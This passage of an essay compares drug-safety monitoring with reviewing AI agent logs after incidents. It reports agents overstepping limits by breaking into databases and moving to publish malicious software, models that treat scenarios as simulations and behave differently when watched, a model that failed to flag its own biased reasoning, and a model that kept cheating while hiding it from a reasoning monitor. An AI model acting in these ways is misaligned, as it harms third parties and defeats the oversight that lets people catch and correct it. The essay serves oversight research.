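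A log review is less likely than drug-safety monitoring to raise a false alarm about whether something happened. If network records show an agent logging in to a stranger's database, no later trial will reverse that finding. Claims about how prone a model is to such behaviour are more open to reversal, like the claim about rosiglitazone. Anthropic's figure of 82% for severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 came from a simulation in which an automated auditor was trying to provoke them, and the company says that a fixed test would probably give a lower rate. It would be badly wrong to report the figure as meaning that Claude attacks people four times out of five.

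Overreacting can also cause similar harm in both fields. Anthropic was right to stop all its hacking evaluations in July, since agents might still have been attacking someone. But labs use those evaluations to find out what a model could do if misused and which safeguards it needs before release. A long halt could leave a lab knowing less about a dangerous model, much as fewer prescriptions may have left some depressed teenagers without treatment.

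An exaggerated alarm also gives the next lab a reason not to report. Regulators can limit this by saying how sure they are and by withdrawing warnings that the evidence turns out not to support, as the FDA eventually did for GLP-1 drugs. If a lab reports a suspected case that is later ruled out, the correction should be as public as the original warning.

### After the warning

Regulators often approve a drug on condition that the company studies it further. Steven Woloshin and colleagues tracked 614 studies that the FDA had required or companies had promised for drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth.

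Warnings don't always change what doctors do. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who had certain conditions or took certain medicines. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the label and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. Walter Smalley and colleagues studied three groups of patients before and after these warnings. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell from 26% to 24% in one group, from 30% to 28% in another and from 60% to 58% in the third.

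In the Mediator case, the head of France's regulator replied in April 2006 to a complaint that benfluorex was still on sale. He wrote that sales had stopped that month, but they continued for more than three years. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the inspectors could not explain how such an answer had been sent.

Labs have made many promises since July, and outsiders can't easily tell which they have kept. Anthropic, for example, said it would also assess the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's case. A public list of such commitments, with a date beside each, would take almost no work. The FDA publishes the status of the studies it has required, which allowed Woloshin to count them.

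Labs have one great advantage here, because they can put a new model into the old situation straight away, while Smalley had to wait a year to see whether doctors had changed their behavior. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident from the point where the model had committed itself to publishing malicious software. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, despite being newer and having an otherwise good record. A lab that tested its fix on only the most famous incident would have missed this.

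These reruns covered a single turn that followed another model's actions. A model might act differently if its own actions had led to that point.

### Failures that drugs do not have

Labs often replace a model before anyone has finished studying it. By the end of an eight-month study, most customers would probably be using the model's successor. Rofecoxib, by contrast, was on sale for more than five years, so a result that arrived in the fourth year still mattered to patients. Anthropic found it hard to draw broad conclusions from its four incidents, which involved four models trained months apart and by different methods.

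Some of the research would still be useful, particularly on causes that carry over from one model to the next. But researchers can do it only if the old model still exists. Drug manufacturers keep samples of each batch for later testing. METR could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. A lab could keep a copy that only investigators can use.

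The second problem is that the AI models labs use to read transcripts often come from the same family as the agent under review. Anthropic's reruns contain some evidence of what can go wrong. Researchers asked several models, just after a harmful step in a transcript, whether the reasoning had been biased. On its own incident, Mythos 5 answered yes only about 23% of the time. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and the much older Opus 4.6 did so nearly every time.

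Mythos 5 would therefore have been a poor reviewer of its own incident, while an older model might have done well. Three Claude models passed, so a model from the same company doesn't always fail. Answering direct questions about a known incident, as these models did, is also easier than spotting one among millions of logs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, gives a more general reason for worry. AI judges tended to favour models that made similar mistakes to their own, and models' mistakes were becoming more alike as they improved.

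Medical experts can share blind spots too, as those who accepted the explanation about naproxen did. But a regulator can bring in a cardiologist who has never worked with the company. The AI equivalent is to use another developer's model as the reviewer. If that model is open-weight, the lab can run it on its own computers and keep the transcripts away from competitors, though the reviewer would be somewhat less capable.

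The third problem is that an agent may behave differently because someone is studying it. Patients do this too, which is why trials use placebos, but the drug does not. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the model had decided that something was fake in every run with a severely harmful action. In 76% of such runs by Mythos 5, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors.

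The model was right that the researchers had built a simulation, which makes the result very hard to interpret. A model that detects a test might behave worse than it would in real life because nobody can get hurt, or better because its behaviour may be graded. Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

Old logs avoid only part of this problem. Nobody was planning a study when the agent produced them, but the July incidents happened during tests, and Anthropic suspects that training mostly in simulated settings has made its models too quick to conclude that they are in a simulation.

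Acting on what a log review finds could also make later misbehaviour harder to detect, a problem drug companies don't face when they act on a safety review. If a lab penalises models for the reasoning that revealed bad behaviour, it may get models that misbehave without writing that reasoning down. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in 2025 when they trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. The model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. Labs can reduce the risk by fixing the faulty tasks and environments that a review reveals, and by not using the review's monitors to grade models during training. They should also keep searching network records, which can show connections that a model leaves out of its reasoning.
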